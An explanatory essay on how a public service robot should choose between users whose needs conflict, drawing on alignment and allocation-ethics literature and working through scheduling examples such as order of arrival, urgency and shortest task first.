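# How to judge a service robot's choice between users whose values conflict

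## What does a robot decide when two people need it at once?

Service robots do useful tasks for people outside industrial production. Some work in places open to the public, such as hospitals, stations, airports and shopping centres, where they guide visitors, carry goods or give information. A robot that is leading one person through a building cannot lead another person somewhere else at the same time, so when a second request arrives, one of them has to wait. Deciding who waits is called arbitration. The decision depends partly on technical matters of maps, batteries and timing, and partly on a view of who matters more at that moment. The robot acts on that view even if nobody has written it down.

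*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple case. A guide robot in a shopping centre is taking Alice, who is in a hurry and has a small child with her, to the bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks it to lead him to the pharmacy. The robot can make Bob wait or leave Alice to help him. Both have registered through an app, and the robot may learn about their circumstances from the app or its own sensors, but it may not tell either of them what it knows about the other. The case is useful because it has so few parts, but Alice and Bob are fictional and the study ran in a simulator, so it provides no evidence about real shoppers.

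### Three conflicts in one corridor

Most obviously, Alice and Bob compete for the robot's time. With one robot and two destinations, one of them will arrive later because the robot serves the other first. Making a person wait for this reason is called deferral. A spare robot would end this conflict, and Reichert and colleagues suggest future work on a fleet in which the robot calls another one for whoever has to wait.

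Suppose instead that the pharmacy is on the way to the bathroom and the robot takes Alice and Bob together. Neither has to wait for the robot, but Alice wants to hurry by the shortest route, while Bob wants to go slowly and pause halfway. They now disagree about how the robot should do a single task. Unlike when they needed to go to different places, they could compromise by choosing a pace between the two they prefer.

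They may also disagree about who ought to have priority, and not always out of self-interest. Bob may badly want to reach the pharmacy and still believe that a parent with a small child should go before him. He and Alice then both want the robot but agree that it should help her first. A shopper on a bench, who wants nothing from the robot, may think it a disgrace to keep an old man standing. A second robot would not change her mind, and the disagreement would shift to who should get the nearer one.

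These problems should be kept separate because they have different remedies. A faster robot shortens Bob's wait but gives him no reason to accept waiting, and an engineer can't learn how fast Bob can walk from a survey of moral opinion.

### Who has a stake

Alice is the active user, the person the robot is serving when another request arrives. Bob, who makes that request, is the interrupting user. The labels depend only on timing. If Bob had met the robot a minute earlier, they would have been swapped, even though the child and Bob's age would be the same.

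A bystander is a person who is affected by the robot but has asked nothing of it. The woman on the bench is a bystander, and so, strictly, is Alice's child, whose need for the bathroom may be the most urgent need in the scene but who appears in the robot's data only as a fact about Alice. Some robots in public places deal only with bystanders. ABM, a facilities company, has demonstrated a robotic "dog" that monitors air quality in a terminal at New York's LaGuardia Airport. According to AviationPros' *Meet the New Robot Dog Patrolling LaGuardia Airport*, it freezes if anyone comes too close. Even there, somebody has decided whose interest gives way, since the robot interrupts its inspection for a child who wants to play.

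If Bob had stayed on the bench and sent the robot to fetch his medicine, he would be an absent user. He could not see that someone had stopped the robot on its way, or speak up. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) covers users like him because it includes people who interact with a system, people it represents and people it affects.

The deployer is the hospital, station, council or company that puts the robot into service and sets its rules. Staff act for the deployer on the spot. In *Designing for Disagreement*, Ng (2026) imagines a robot run by a language model in a concourse between a station and a mall. The deployer defines a short menu of prioritisation rules, which state who is served first, such as by order of arrival or greatest urgency. Authorised staff pick one rule for a shift. Users can challenge a particular decision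 to make them wait but cannot change the rule. Ng proposes this as a design and reports no test of it. Whether a deployer should have so much say is a separate question.

### Values, needs and the law

Research on robots uses "value" in more than one sense, and *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) compares two definitions. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as deeply held beliefs, tied to emotion, that motivate people to pursue goals such as independence or justice and that apply across situations. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that calling a thing good means claiming that it has other properties, which give people reasons to act towards it in certain ways. Abbo and colleagues prefer Scanlon's account for robots because it imposes fewer constraints. It also suits choosing between users fairly well, because a designer cannot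 program kindness directly but can list facts, such as a child's distress or an unsteady walk, that give a robot reason to serve someone sooner.

A preference is what a person would choose from the options on offer. A need is something a person suffers without, whether or not they want it. Bob may ask for the pharmacy in the same words whether he has run out of heart tablets or would like to look at the sun creams.

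An ethical preference is a preference about how to treat people when their interests compete. Reichert and colleagues give the example of an airport user who would want an elderly person to have the lift first. In their system such a preference applies to everyone alike, so a user who wants emergencies to come first gives precedence to strangers' emergencies as well as to their own. This separates an ethical preference from a plain wish to go first, and it is what allows Bob to side with Alice. (The robot in their study settles the case by an internal negotiation between the two users' ethical preferences.)

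Law, regulation and safety requirements rule out some of a robot's options before users' preferences count. Autili and colleagues call these constraints hard ethics and the choices still open within them soft ethics, adapting a distinction from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A robot that knocked over a shopper to save Alice time would break a hard constraint. Whether to serve Alice or Bob first is presumably a soft question in most shopping centres. Autili and colleagues think such questions can have several defensible answers and that regulation alone cannot settle them.

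In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, Floridi (2018) defines hard ethics as the moral reasoning that makes or shapes the law. It can also oppose existing law, and one of his examples is its part in dismantling apartheid. Soft ethics concerns what should be done beyond complying with existing regulation. The robotics papers instead use "hard ethics" to mean the law itself. This gives programmers the fixed limits they need, but it leaves out moral reasoning about what the law should be. If a country's disability law required too little of shopping centres, Floridi's hard ethics would include the case for changing it, while a robot built on the newer usage would take the weak law as given. Floridi thought soft ethics was a suitable guide only where regulation is already morally sound. Reichert and colleagues also narrow soft ethics by equating it with users' ethical preferences,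 which leaves no obvious place for the deployer's choices.

### What "aligned" could mean here

Value alignment usually means making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions or values. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) objects that this definition leaves out for whom the system is aligned, to what degree and by what standard. He borrows the term "principal" from economics, where it means someone who delegates a task to an agent. His principals can include users, designers, companies and people whom the system merely affects. On his account, a system can perform almost perfectly, in full view, and still be misaligned because it serves one group of principals at the expense of others.

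When Alice and Bob compete for one robot, alignment might mean matching each user's wishes, which the robot can't do for both of them. It might mean matching the users' ethical preferences, meaning what they think is fair to everyone. Or it might mean matching a standard that holds whatever the users think, such as a duty to put urgent medical need first.

Changing one fact makes these senses of alignment conflict. Suppose Bob is going to the pharmacy for an inhaler he needs within minutes, and he and Alice both hold, as a fixed principle, that parents with small children go first. They want to go to different places, and their shared idea of fairness favours Alice, while the medical standard favours Bob. Whatever the robot does will be aligned in one sense and misaligned in another, so a report that it was aligned needs to specify the sense. Reichert and colleagues in effect mix the senses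 by letting users' ethical preferences govern ordinary cases and certain emergencies override them.

Baum (2025) argues in *Disentangling AI Alignment* that morality, law and usefulness to the user are separate standards, which can conflict even when everyone agrees about morality. This counts against treating the outside standard as the real one and the others as approximations to it. In Baum's example, everyone comes to accept a single correct moral theory, and engineers build it into every machine. The Jones family sends a robot out for the weekly shopping and never sees it again, because the theory ranks building wells for the world's poorest people above running errands for well-off people. A guide robot built on the same theory would abandon both Alice and Bob.

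He therefore asks of any claim to alignment what its aim is (safety, legality, ethicality and so on), whether its scope is the outcome or the execution, and whether it concerns an individual or a collective. He defines ethicality only relative to a named moral standard X: the larger the share of a robot's behaviour that is consistent with X, the more "X-ethical" the robot. The same afternoon's work in the shopping centre gets a different score under a different X. Where X should come from remains open. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, looks to principles that emerge from suitable processes and meet a standard of public justification.

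### Why a scheduler already makes a value choice

Treating the two requests as a scheduling problem still favours somebody, because the engineer must choose a quantity for the scheduler to minimise. Reichert and colleagues observe that much of the research on interrupted robots has taken this approach, using fixed priorities or central control, and has focused on efficiency and safety.

If a scheduler minimises the average time until people reach their destinations, it will pick the faster walker when two people have equally far to go. In an invented example, the bathroom and the pharmacy are each 120 metres away, Alice, carrying the child, walks at 1.2 metres per second, Bob walks at 0.6, and the robot takes no time to get from one to the other. Alice's trip takes 100 seconds and Bob's takes 200. If Alice goes first, she arrives after 100 seconds and he arrives after 300, an average of 200.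 If Bob goes first, he arrives after 200 seconds and she arrives after 300, an average of 250. The scheduler therefore picks Alice. Over a year, it would tend to keep elderly and disabled people waiting, even though its code doesn't refer to age or disability.

The engineer can correct for this by counting each of Bob's seconds *w* times. The weighted total wait is then 100 + 300*w* if the robot serves Alice first and 300 + 200*w* if it serves Bob first, so Bob goes first whenever *w* is greater than 2. The engineer can't find out whether *w* ought to be 1 or 3 by measuring the building. Leaving it at 1 is also a judgement, because it assumes that a second of waiting counts the same whoever waits.

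Serving people in order of arrival requires no weights, so it ignores how much each person needs help. Reichert and colleagues use first come, first served when their negotiation ends without agreement, and they describe such defaults as informed by hard ethics. But probably no law requires a shopping centre to keep a queue, so this looks more like a choice of soft ethics that somebody made in advance. Ng argues more generally that when reasonable principles conflict, any silent default is a value commitment. Even which of two speakers the robot turns to and acknowledges can reflect such a commitment.

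### Public places, and the robots now in them

These choices are easier in a home, where people know each other. A family can argue about whose turn it is, and someone who has to wait today may go first tomorrow. Alice and Bob are strangers who may never meet again, so Bob can't expect to be compensated later for waiting, and the robot can't fully explain the wait to him without revealing Alice's circumstances. Neither owns the robot, so neither can simply claim it.

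People also expect a public service to treat them equally. Abbo and colleagues cite earlier work on public-service chatbots that identified 14 values, including fairness and accountability. Their own review is less helpful here because it deliberately excludes service robots, and its 43 publications concern care, education and the home. The shopping-centre robot may fall short of equal treatment even before one user interrupts another. It serves registered customers, and those who withhold details may get a different result. For example, someone who prefers not to disclose information about his health may wait longer.

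Robots that could meet two users like Alice and Bob at once already work in airports, but there is little public information about how they choose between people. In March 2026, the city-owned San José Mineta International Airport in California began a four-month pilot of a humanoid named José. Its maker, IntBot (2026), announced that José would greet travellers near Gate 24 and answer questions in more than 50 languages as the airport prepared for World Cup crowds. The announcement doesn't include a rule for two travellers who speak at once. Fox News' *AI robot now helps travelers at San José airport* describes software that combines vision, audio and language to decide when and how to interact with people in busy spaces. This is a kind of arbitration, but the article doesn't state the rule. Its promise of "instant answers without lines" will hold only while travellers come one at a time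 or José can hold several conversations at once.

Falconer (2026), in *ANA and avatarin roll out remote passenger support using 'newme' robots*, reports that All Nippon Airways and its partner avatarin are extending passenger support at regional airports through robots operated remotely from Kansai International Airport. A human operator can choose whom to answer, so the choice between users depends at least partly on staff instructions.

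With WHILL's self-driving mobility devices, conflicts between users are more likely before a ride than during one. *ABM and LaGuardia Gateway Partners launch robotics pilot in Terminal B* (Centre for Aviation, 2026) mentions an earlier trial of the devices at London Heathrow's Terminal 3, in which ABM took part. By WHILL's own count, they are in 26 airports and facilities worldwide. A passenger rides to a destination and the device then drives itself back to its home location, so an interruption like Bob's, halfway through someone else's journey, seems unlikely. Two passengers can still want the last available device, which then goes either to whoever came first or to whoever finds walking hardest.

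## Whose values should the robot follow?

An engineer, an airport manager or a legislator might set the rule for handing out an airport's last self-driving chair. Authority over such choices could lie with the users present, the deployer and its professional staff, the public through law or a representative process, or everyone the robot affects. The arguments for each come mostly from philosophers and from engineers proposing designs. There is little evidence about what people want, and the most relevant poll was about care robots at home.

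### The users who are present

Alice and Bob will live with the consequences of the robot's choice, and each knows things about their own day that no manager could know. Autili and colleagues add an engineering reason to listen to them. Engineers normally settle a system's requirements before release, then test the system against them. Ethical preferences don't fit this process because designers can observe little of what people will expect, what is acceptable depends on the situation, and even a written requirement can have several reasonable readings.

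Autili and colleagues give the example of a drone that monitors the environment. People living under its route may object to filming that would bother nobody over a nature reserve, and the acceptable disturbance to wildlife may change with the season. The researchers therefore want engineers to treat ethical preferences as runtime requirements, which the system collects, acts on and revises while it is working, within the limits of law and safety. Designers would still write "meta-requirements", which state how the system learns about preferences, detects conflicts and stays within those limits, but would leave the preferences themselves to be filled in later.

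This approach would suit a guide robot in some ways. "Parents with small children first" may work in a shopping centre on a Saturday but make little sense outside an eye clinic, where most of the people waiting are old and see badly. A robot that kept collecting preferences could learn the difference. But Autili and colleagues offer a research agenda, not a working system, and one of their open questions is how to update requirements from feedback without letting people manipulate them. Without some safeguard, shoppers who complain often would have the most influence over the robot's behaviour.

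Reichert and colleagues' simulated guide robot shows more concretely what users would control. Each user has an ethical profile that ranks considerations for a given context. Each item is a disposition, such as "give precedence to elderly people", with a rank from 1 to 5. One user, Bob, gives 5 to people with a small child, 4 to elderly people and 3 to people in urgent situations. To compare two requests using Bob's profile, the robot adds up the ranks of the conditions each person meets.

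Each rank applies to everybody, including Bob, but he can still choose ranks that suit him. Suppose he has the robot and Alice interrupts. His profile gives her a score of 8, for the child and the urgency, and gives him 4 for his age, so he gives way. If he had ranked both of her dispositions at 1, she would score 2 and he would keep the robot. That profile would still treat all parents the same as each other, and all elderly people the same as each other.

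Users also don't write the list that they rank. Reichert and colleagues admit that designers may unconsciously build in their own beliefs when choosing the dispositions, and recommend involving ethicists or groups of users. A shopper who cares most about how long people have already waited could not express that with the example list, because none of its six dispositions mentions waiting. So even the answer that gives users the most power leaves a good deal of it with whoever writes the list.

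### Preferences about other people

Suppose Carol registers and thinks the robot should serve disabled people last. She can't say so directly on the form, because every disposition gives precedence to somebody and the lowest rank is 1. But she can rank disabled people at 1 and every other group at 5, which has much the same effect. In many countries, discrimination law would probably stop a deployer from acting on her ranking. Such law might not protect tourists if a designer had listed "local residents" and enough users ranked it highly.

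The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had a general objection to counting such wishes. According to a summary by BLTC Research, which runs a website on utilitarianism, his *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) distinguishes personal preferences, which are about what the person holding them does or gets, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. He held that a utilitarian calculation should ignore external preferences, because including them counts some people twice and so denies the others equal consideration.

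In an invented example of this double counting, Erin and Frank want the robot equally badly, and it adds up the wishes of every registered shopper. Erin's wish and Frank's cancel out. Fifty other shoppers need nothing from the robot but think that parents deserve better treatment than childless people. Erin is a parent and Frank is childless, so she wins by fifty because of those shoppers' views, even though his need is as great as hers.

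In the 1970s, the economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, proposed a narrower filter that excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. He argued that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill towards other people. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses filters of this kind under the heading "laundering preferences" and covers political and moral preferences in a separate section.

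An ethical profile about who deserves precedence consists entirely of external preferences. It contains Bob's opinion about how the robot should treat parents, disabled people and others, including himself, but not his wish to reach the pharmacy. A designer who applied Dworkin's filter strictly would remove everything in the profile.

Harsanyi's filter would keep kind preferences and remove hostile ones, but a robot that can guide only one person at a time can't easily tell them apart. Putting one person first makes another wait, and a rank doesn't show the motive behind it. Alice ranks elderly and disabled people at 2, the lowest rank she gives anyone. She may have chosen that rank because she dislikes them, or because she thinks ill people and parents usually need a guide more.

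Dworkin's objection is weaker in the two-user design than it first seems. The robot transfers its service by agreement only when one user's profile ranks the other person's circumstances above the user's own. Each profile therefore determines only whether its owner gives way, and if neither does, the robot falls back on a default such as order of arrival. Carol's profile can make her refuse to yield to a man in a wheelchair, but it can't take the robot from him if he had it first. Bob's opinion that parents should go first likewise lets the robot use Bob's time to serve Alice.

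The objection also applies when a designer pools profiles. Reichert and colleagues describe a case in which several interrupting users agree that one of them should have the robot, but the active user disagrees. They leave open which policy the robot should follow. If the majority wins, the active user loses the robot because of strangers' views about what that person deserves. Pooling can also be less visible, because Reichert and colleagues allow profiles to start from defaults or develop from users' feedback. As Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), studying what people choose or believe can't establish what a system ought to do, because the people may be wrong. A default learned from a thousand shoppers with Carol's attitude would put that attitude in the profile of a newcomer who had never thought about it.

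For many users, a profile does seem to record moral judgements, and Bob's belief that parents should go first seems different from a taste like wanting tea. But if the robot needs good moral judgement, it is hard to see why it should rely on the two people who happen to be in front of it, since both want something.

### The deployer and its staff

A hospital that deploys a robot knows the building and its patients, and it has to answer for accidents. It can publish a rule that visitors learn before they arrive, whereas Alice can't know which profile she'll encounter. Its staff also know things that no app records. A nurse who sees Bob's grey face and hears him wheeze has better information about his need than either user's ranking of "health conditions" provides.

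Baum and Steingrüber (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, contrast democratic approaches to choosing a system's norms, in which the affected stakeholders decide, with "epistocratic" ones, which defer to normative experts. Deferring to staff resembles the epistocratic approach, but staff expertise is professional rather than normative. A nurse's knowledge of breathing doesn't obviously help her decide whether a hurried parent should go before a tired old man when neither is ill, and a security guard in a shopping centre has no professional training that bears on this question.

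The main worry about the deployer is that it has its own interests. A shopping centre could send its robot first to people with loyalty cards, or steer everyone past the shops that pay the highest rent. The robot would be doing what its owner wanted, but it would also fit LaCroix's description of a system that serves one group of principals at the expense of others. Professional duties give patients some protection against this, since a nurse owes them care whatever her manager prefers, but a leasing manager owes shoppers much less.

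Giving authority to "the hospital" also leaves open who in the hospital has it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines a similar gap in the training of language models. Annotators mark which of two responses better fits a set of principles, and when the principles conflict, they decide which one prevails. The paper calls this latitude alignment discretion and likens annotators to judges. It warns of "alignment-washing", in which a process creates a false sense of ethical compliance. Its evidence comes from two datasets of annotated text and doesn't directly cover robots, but the same gap could easily arise with them. If a hospital announces that its robot serves the most urgent request first, a technician whom patients probably won't know about makes many of the decisions by setting the threshold for "urgent".

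### What owning the robot settles

The deployer might say that it owns the robot. In February 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank concerned with robot policy, asked the public how much ownership matters. *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?*, the invitation published on Robohub, cites an earlier poll about cars in unavoidable fatal accidents. Some people in that poll who wanted the car to protect its passengers gave the reason "I bought the car."

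The new poll used two fictional patients. Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, relies on a care robot because she can't fetch things herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells the robot to bring her an alcoholic drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and has lost the use of his right side after a stroke. He tells his robot to bring him junk food against his doctor's advice. Respondents said how often the robot should obey, from never to always, if the patient owned it and if someone else did.

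Open Roboethics Institute's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* reports a poll with 325 responses. More than three quarters of respondents said that a robot owned by the patient should obey at least some of the time. Fewer than half said the same of a robot owned by somebody else, and almost half of those who answered "always" for the patient's own robot answered "never" for that one. Yet when asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owns it, respondents split evenly.

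Respondents' answers to the cases don't necessarily contradict their answers to the direct question. If half of the respondents thought that ownership should matter, those people alone could account for the fall from somewhat over three quarters to somewhat under half. To show a contradiction, the write-up would have to compare each person's answers to the cases with their answer to the direct question, which it doesn't do. The direct question also gave a family member, a hospital and an insurance company as examples of owners. Someone could believe that it matters whether Emma owns the robot, but not which outsider owns it if she doesn't.

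The poll's respondents were volunteers judging imaginary people, and neither patient was competing with another user, so the poll doesn't show who should go first in a corridor. It does suggest that many people think ownership affects how much obedience a user can expect. But in the comments, some respondents put the patient's health above everything, including ownership, and one suggested that the patient and the doctor should go through the robot's programming together.

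The "owner" of a publicly funded robot could be the body that holds legal title, the staff who control the robot or the taxpayers who paid for it. A council that leases the robot may not hold title. If Bob claims the robot as a taxpayer, Alice can make the same claim, so shared ownership gives neither of them the command that Emma has over a robot she bought. A tourist who has paid no local tax may still need the robot more than either of them.

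Public money also seems to increase the deployer's obligations. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI when it operates within a society's main institutions. The system must then meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. These norms would plausibly cover a robot in a public hospital but might not cover a shop's robot, though the shop would still have to obey the law.

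### The public, through law or a representative process

Gabriel's 2020 paper contains the fullest argument against leaving the decision to whoever is present or in charge. He doubts that any existing moral theory captures the whole truth. Even if one did, he argues, its supporters could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reason, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building a single doctrine into powerful machines would then impose it on people who reject it. It is better to ask whether there is a fair way to choose principles while people still disagree.

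He takes the idea of an "overlapping consensus" from the political philosopher John Rawls. People with different moral outlooks can agree on principles for one limited subject, each for their own reasons. One shopper might want the robot to put medical emergencies first because life is sacred, another because she would want the same for herself, and a third because it prevents the most suffering.

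Human rights are Gabriel's first candidate for such a consensus, because several cultural traditions support them on different grounds. But he notes that negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, have wide support but give no guidance on some questions, such as which goals to prioritise, and the guide robot faces that question. Positive rights, such as the right to health care, give more guidance on priorities but have less support. Gabriel is also cautious about published codes of AI ethics. Anna Jobin and colleagues studied 84 documents and found convergence on five principles, including justice and fairness, but substantive disagreement about what they meant. Of two people who both want a "fair" guide robot, one may want a strict queue and the other equal average waits for slow and fast walkers.

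Another of Gabriel's proposals uses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. A chooser who might turn out to be Alice, Bob or the woman on the bench has no reason to favour any of them. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people in this position would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, and so would lean towards egalitarian principles or priority for the worst-off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* adds that the public can understand and evaluate a stated principle more easily than a large dataset of individual choices. However, even if Bob would have agreed to a principle behind the veil, he has not actually agreed to it, and he may object when the robot makes him wait.

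Law has the advantage that it already exists. Legislatures pass it in public, and it binds every deployer. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) proposes a "law-first" approach to alignment and observes that earlier writers saw law as a constraint from above. Law that only prohibits certain conduct would not settle which user the robot should serve first. A legislature could write that order into a statute, but it would have to anticipate settings as varied as bathrooms, pharmacies, lifts and boarding gates. Autili and colleagues turned to runtime requirements because of this difficulty.

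A representative process, such as a panel of residents, could be more specific to the place where the robot works, but its members would need to do more than list values. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* examines teams that answered a call from OpenAI, most of which aimed to produce general principles for AI to follow. It points out that it isn't obvious when a system is upholding a principle, or what it should do when two principles conflict. A panel that endorsed both "help those in need" and "don't abandon someone halfway" would not have resolved the conflict between Alice and Bob.

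### Everyone the robot affects

A panel of city residents would also leave out many of the people in the building. Most travellers at an airport may live elsewhere, and children can't vote. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling start from a wider group. They reject two common targets for alignment, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because both give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties. A robot instructed to be helpful, for example, would have no basis for choosing between Alice and Bob. Both targets also neglect the need to justify a system's operation to the people it affects. They instead define alignment as treating claims fairly, and they want systems to be aligned with the principles that fair processes produce.

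*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a similar role for principles, which would set out the proper scope and character of each party's claims and could vary with local customs and the practice in question. Thinking in terms of claims helps with hostile users, because a claim in the ordinary sense needs a reason that other people can weigh. Bob's painful legs give him such a reason, but Carol's wish to see disabled people wait does not give her one.

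It also helps to limit what a bystander can demand. The woman on the bench can claim that the robot should not block her way or film her without good reason. Her opinion that it's a disgrace to keep an old man standing is an external preference. She can argue for it as a citizen when the public discusses the rules, but it would be odd for the robot to weigh her indignation against Alice's wait. Alice's child has a strong claim but can hardly express it, so somebody has to speak for the child. Autili and colleagues list how to handle people who cannot or do not take part as one of the unsolved problems of negotiating at runtime.

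Claims also differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper and the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The claim of a passer-by who has to step aside would count for less than that of a man who needs heart tablets. But somebody has to judge how strong each claim is, and that person gets much of the power that the principles were supposed to distribute.

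*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) raises a related objection to alignment by principles in general, arguing that a general principle doesn't determine how it applies in a particular case. It says that accounts of alignment should cover how a system interprets its principles and how those judgements show in its behaviour over time, but it denies that interpretation leaves the system free to decide however it likes. For Gabriel and Keeling, this is probably more a demand for extra work than a refutation, since they already want principles that respond to context. A fair process might have to continue after the panel has finished meeting, for instance by reviewing the cases in which the robot treated someone's need as urgent.

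A harder objection is that no available method delivers the fairness the account needs. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and "constitutional AI", in which a model learns from a written list of principles. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, they find that where reasonable people disagree morally, none of the three provides sufficient grounds for thinking a controversial output correct or makes it politically legitimate to produce it. Gabriel and Keeling can answer that this objection applies to current methods and not to the ideal, but that may not reassure a hospital that has to configure a robot this year.

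*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also calls for standards that people with different values could agree on, but it treats a lack of full agreement as less of a problem. People who can't agree on an outcome may still agree on compensation for whoever it harms. Alice and Bob might never agree on who should go first, but they might both accept that whoever waits gets help from a member of staff or the robot's next trip. The paper adds that standards for AI systems that exercise power over people should be legitimate as well as fair. That seems to apply to a robot that can leave an old man standing in a corridor, although its power is small.

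### Dividing the decisions

The four groups compete less than they seem to, because arbitration involves several decisions. Users know best where they are going, how fast they can walk and how long they can bear to wait. They also have the strongest claim to decide whether to give up their own place, and Dworkin's objection is weakest against this use of an ethical profile. Professional staff are better placed to judge medical urgency, and they can see when the robot has misread a situation. The deployer is well placed to choose a rule for a particular building, provided the choice is public and other people have set limits on it.

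The law should set those limits where they protect people whom users or deployers might mistreat. A wider process that includes non-voters should probably decide which considerations a profile may contain, since the designers who now decide this have no special authority to do so. Bystanders should have a say in how the robot affects their path, safety and privacy.

Some conflicts remain after this division. An airline that pays for a robot will want it to serve business-class passengers first, as it already does with shorter queues, while a passenger who can barely walk will say that help with walking shouldn't depend on the price of a ticket. If the airport is publicly owned, both can appeal to a legitimate authority. A fairly chosen residents' panel may vote to put residents ahead of visitors, and it isn't obvious whether a fair process is enough to make that acceptable.

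People also disagree about the limits of the right to give up one's place. If Bob urgently needs his inhaler but insists on letting Alice go first, many of the people who thought Emma's own robot should bring her the drink would presumably let him. A nurse watching would probably send the robot to the pharmacy for the inhaler.

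## Which rules for deciding who goes first can be defended?

The nurse who sends the robot for Bob's inhaler puts the most urgent need first. She won't always be there, so whoever has authority over the robot has to give it a rule in advance. The obvious candidates are order of arrival, urgency, priority to vulnerable people, shortest task first and a lottery. Philosophers and doctors have debated most of these rules for decades, usually for allocating organs, vaccines or intensive-care beds. The arguments for and against each rule therefore draw on reasoning, arithmetic and some observation of ordinary queues, rather than on trials with robots.

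### Four people and one hospital robot

Suppose four people in a hospital ask one robot for help within a few seconds of each other. A asks first and has a task that takes 12 minutes. B's task takes 3 minutes. C's task takes 5 minutes and must be finished within 8. D, who uses a wheelchair, has a task that takes 8 minutes and must be finished within 40. A and B have no deadline. The robot does one task at a time and loses no time between tasks. The table gives the minutes each person waits before the robot starts their task.

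| Rule | Order | A | B | C | D | Total wait | C's task ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | A, B, C, D | 0 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 47 | minute 20, late |
| Shortest task first | B, C, D, A | 16 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 27 | minute 8, on time |
| Earliest deadline first | C, D, A, B | 13 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 43 | minute 5, on time |
| D first, then arrival | D, A, B, C | 8 | 20 | 23 | 0 | 51 | minute 28, late |

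Shortest task first has by far the lowest total wait. The totals for order of arrival and earliest deadline first are only 4 minutes apart, but C is 12 minutes late under order of arrival and 3 minutes early under earliest deadline first. If C has an appointment for a scan, that difference matters more than any difference in the totals. The total also doesn't show how the waiting is divided among users. Earliest deadline first makes B wait 25 minutes, the longest wait in the table, for a 3-minute errand.

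The total also doesn't account for errands that run long. Shortest task first gets C there at exactly minute 8, so C will be late if B's errand takes a minute longer than the robot estimated. The total counts everyone's minutes equally, as the scheduler did for Alice and Bob. If each of D's minutes counted more than 1.2 times as much as anyone else's, putting D first would do better than serving people in order of arrival.

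D's deadline makes no difference, because the four tasks take 28 minutes in total and D will be on time in any order. A robot that sorts people by deadline still moves D ahead of A and B.

### Organs and errands

The best-known comparison of such rules in medicine is *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, in which Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) assess eight simple principles. They call a principle insufficient if it ignores something morally relevant, and flawed if it lets something irrelevant affect the result. Insufficient principles can still be useful in combination with others, but they would leave out flawed ones altogether. Their proposal, the "complete lives system", combines several principles and gives the best chances to people aged roughly 15 to 40, because people of that age have not yet lived a complete life and could still do so.

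That part doesn't apply to robots. Ten minutes of guidance won't add years to anyone's life, so age is no reason to take a patient of 20 to the X-ray department before a patient of 70. Prognosis and the number of lives saved are also irrelevant except in emergencies, when a hospital should send a person rather than a robot. Persad and colleagues designed the system for life-saving treatments that are always scarce, and thought it premature to extend it even to the rest of health care.

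A robot that serves someone else first usually delays help rather than denying it. A patient who doesn't get a heart may die, while all four people in the example have what they asked for within half an hour. For something indivisible, such as an organ, Persad and colleagues take equal treatment to mean equal chances. A robot can come closer to equal outcomes by evening out its users' waits over a morning.

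The choice of rule also depends on how much information is worth collecting. John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, observe that testing how well a kidney matches a patient costs little compared with the difference a good match makes. A robot that questions A for two minutes about her health to decide who gets a three-minute errand first wastes time in which it could have done most of the errand.

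Other lessons do apply when the stakes are small. Persad and colleagues argue that there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation, so a hospital that tells its robot to follow "medical need" is still making a value judgment. They also want any system to be easy for the public to understand and hard to corrupt. A robot's rule needs both qualities, perhaps more than a transplant list does, because people will encounter the robot in a corridor with nobody there to explain the rule.

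### Order of arrival

John and Millum deny that whoever came first has a general right to go first, though many people feel that there is such a right. They use the example of a supermarket queue. A shopper with a full trolley will take five minutes at the till, and the woman behind him, who has two items, will take one. If she pushes in, their combined time waiting and paying falls from eleven minutes to seven, but most people in his place would be outraged. They wouldn't feel wronged if she used an express till instead, even though she would still arrive after them and leave before them. If people had a general right to be served in order of arrival, she would violate it in both cases.

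On their account, the woman who pushes in wrongs the man because she breaks the rules of a practice she also benefits from. The express till is part of those rules. People who set up a queue must also follow its rules, because they have made a commitment to those who join it. A hospital that puts up a sign saying its robot takes requests in order should therefore keep to that order. But queuing creates no claim by itself. John and Millum doubt that frightened people who line up for a scarce flu drug before the government has decided how to distribute it gain any claim to it from their place in the line.

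They still think order of arrival is often a good rule. The robot can start at once, without finding out who else might need it. People can see how long the line is and decide whether to stay. The rule prevents favouritism, such as a doctor fitting in her golfing partner. Making everyone join the same line also shows that they have equal standing.

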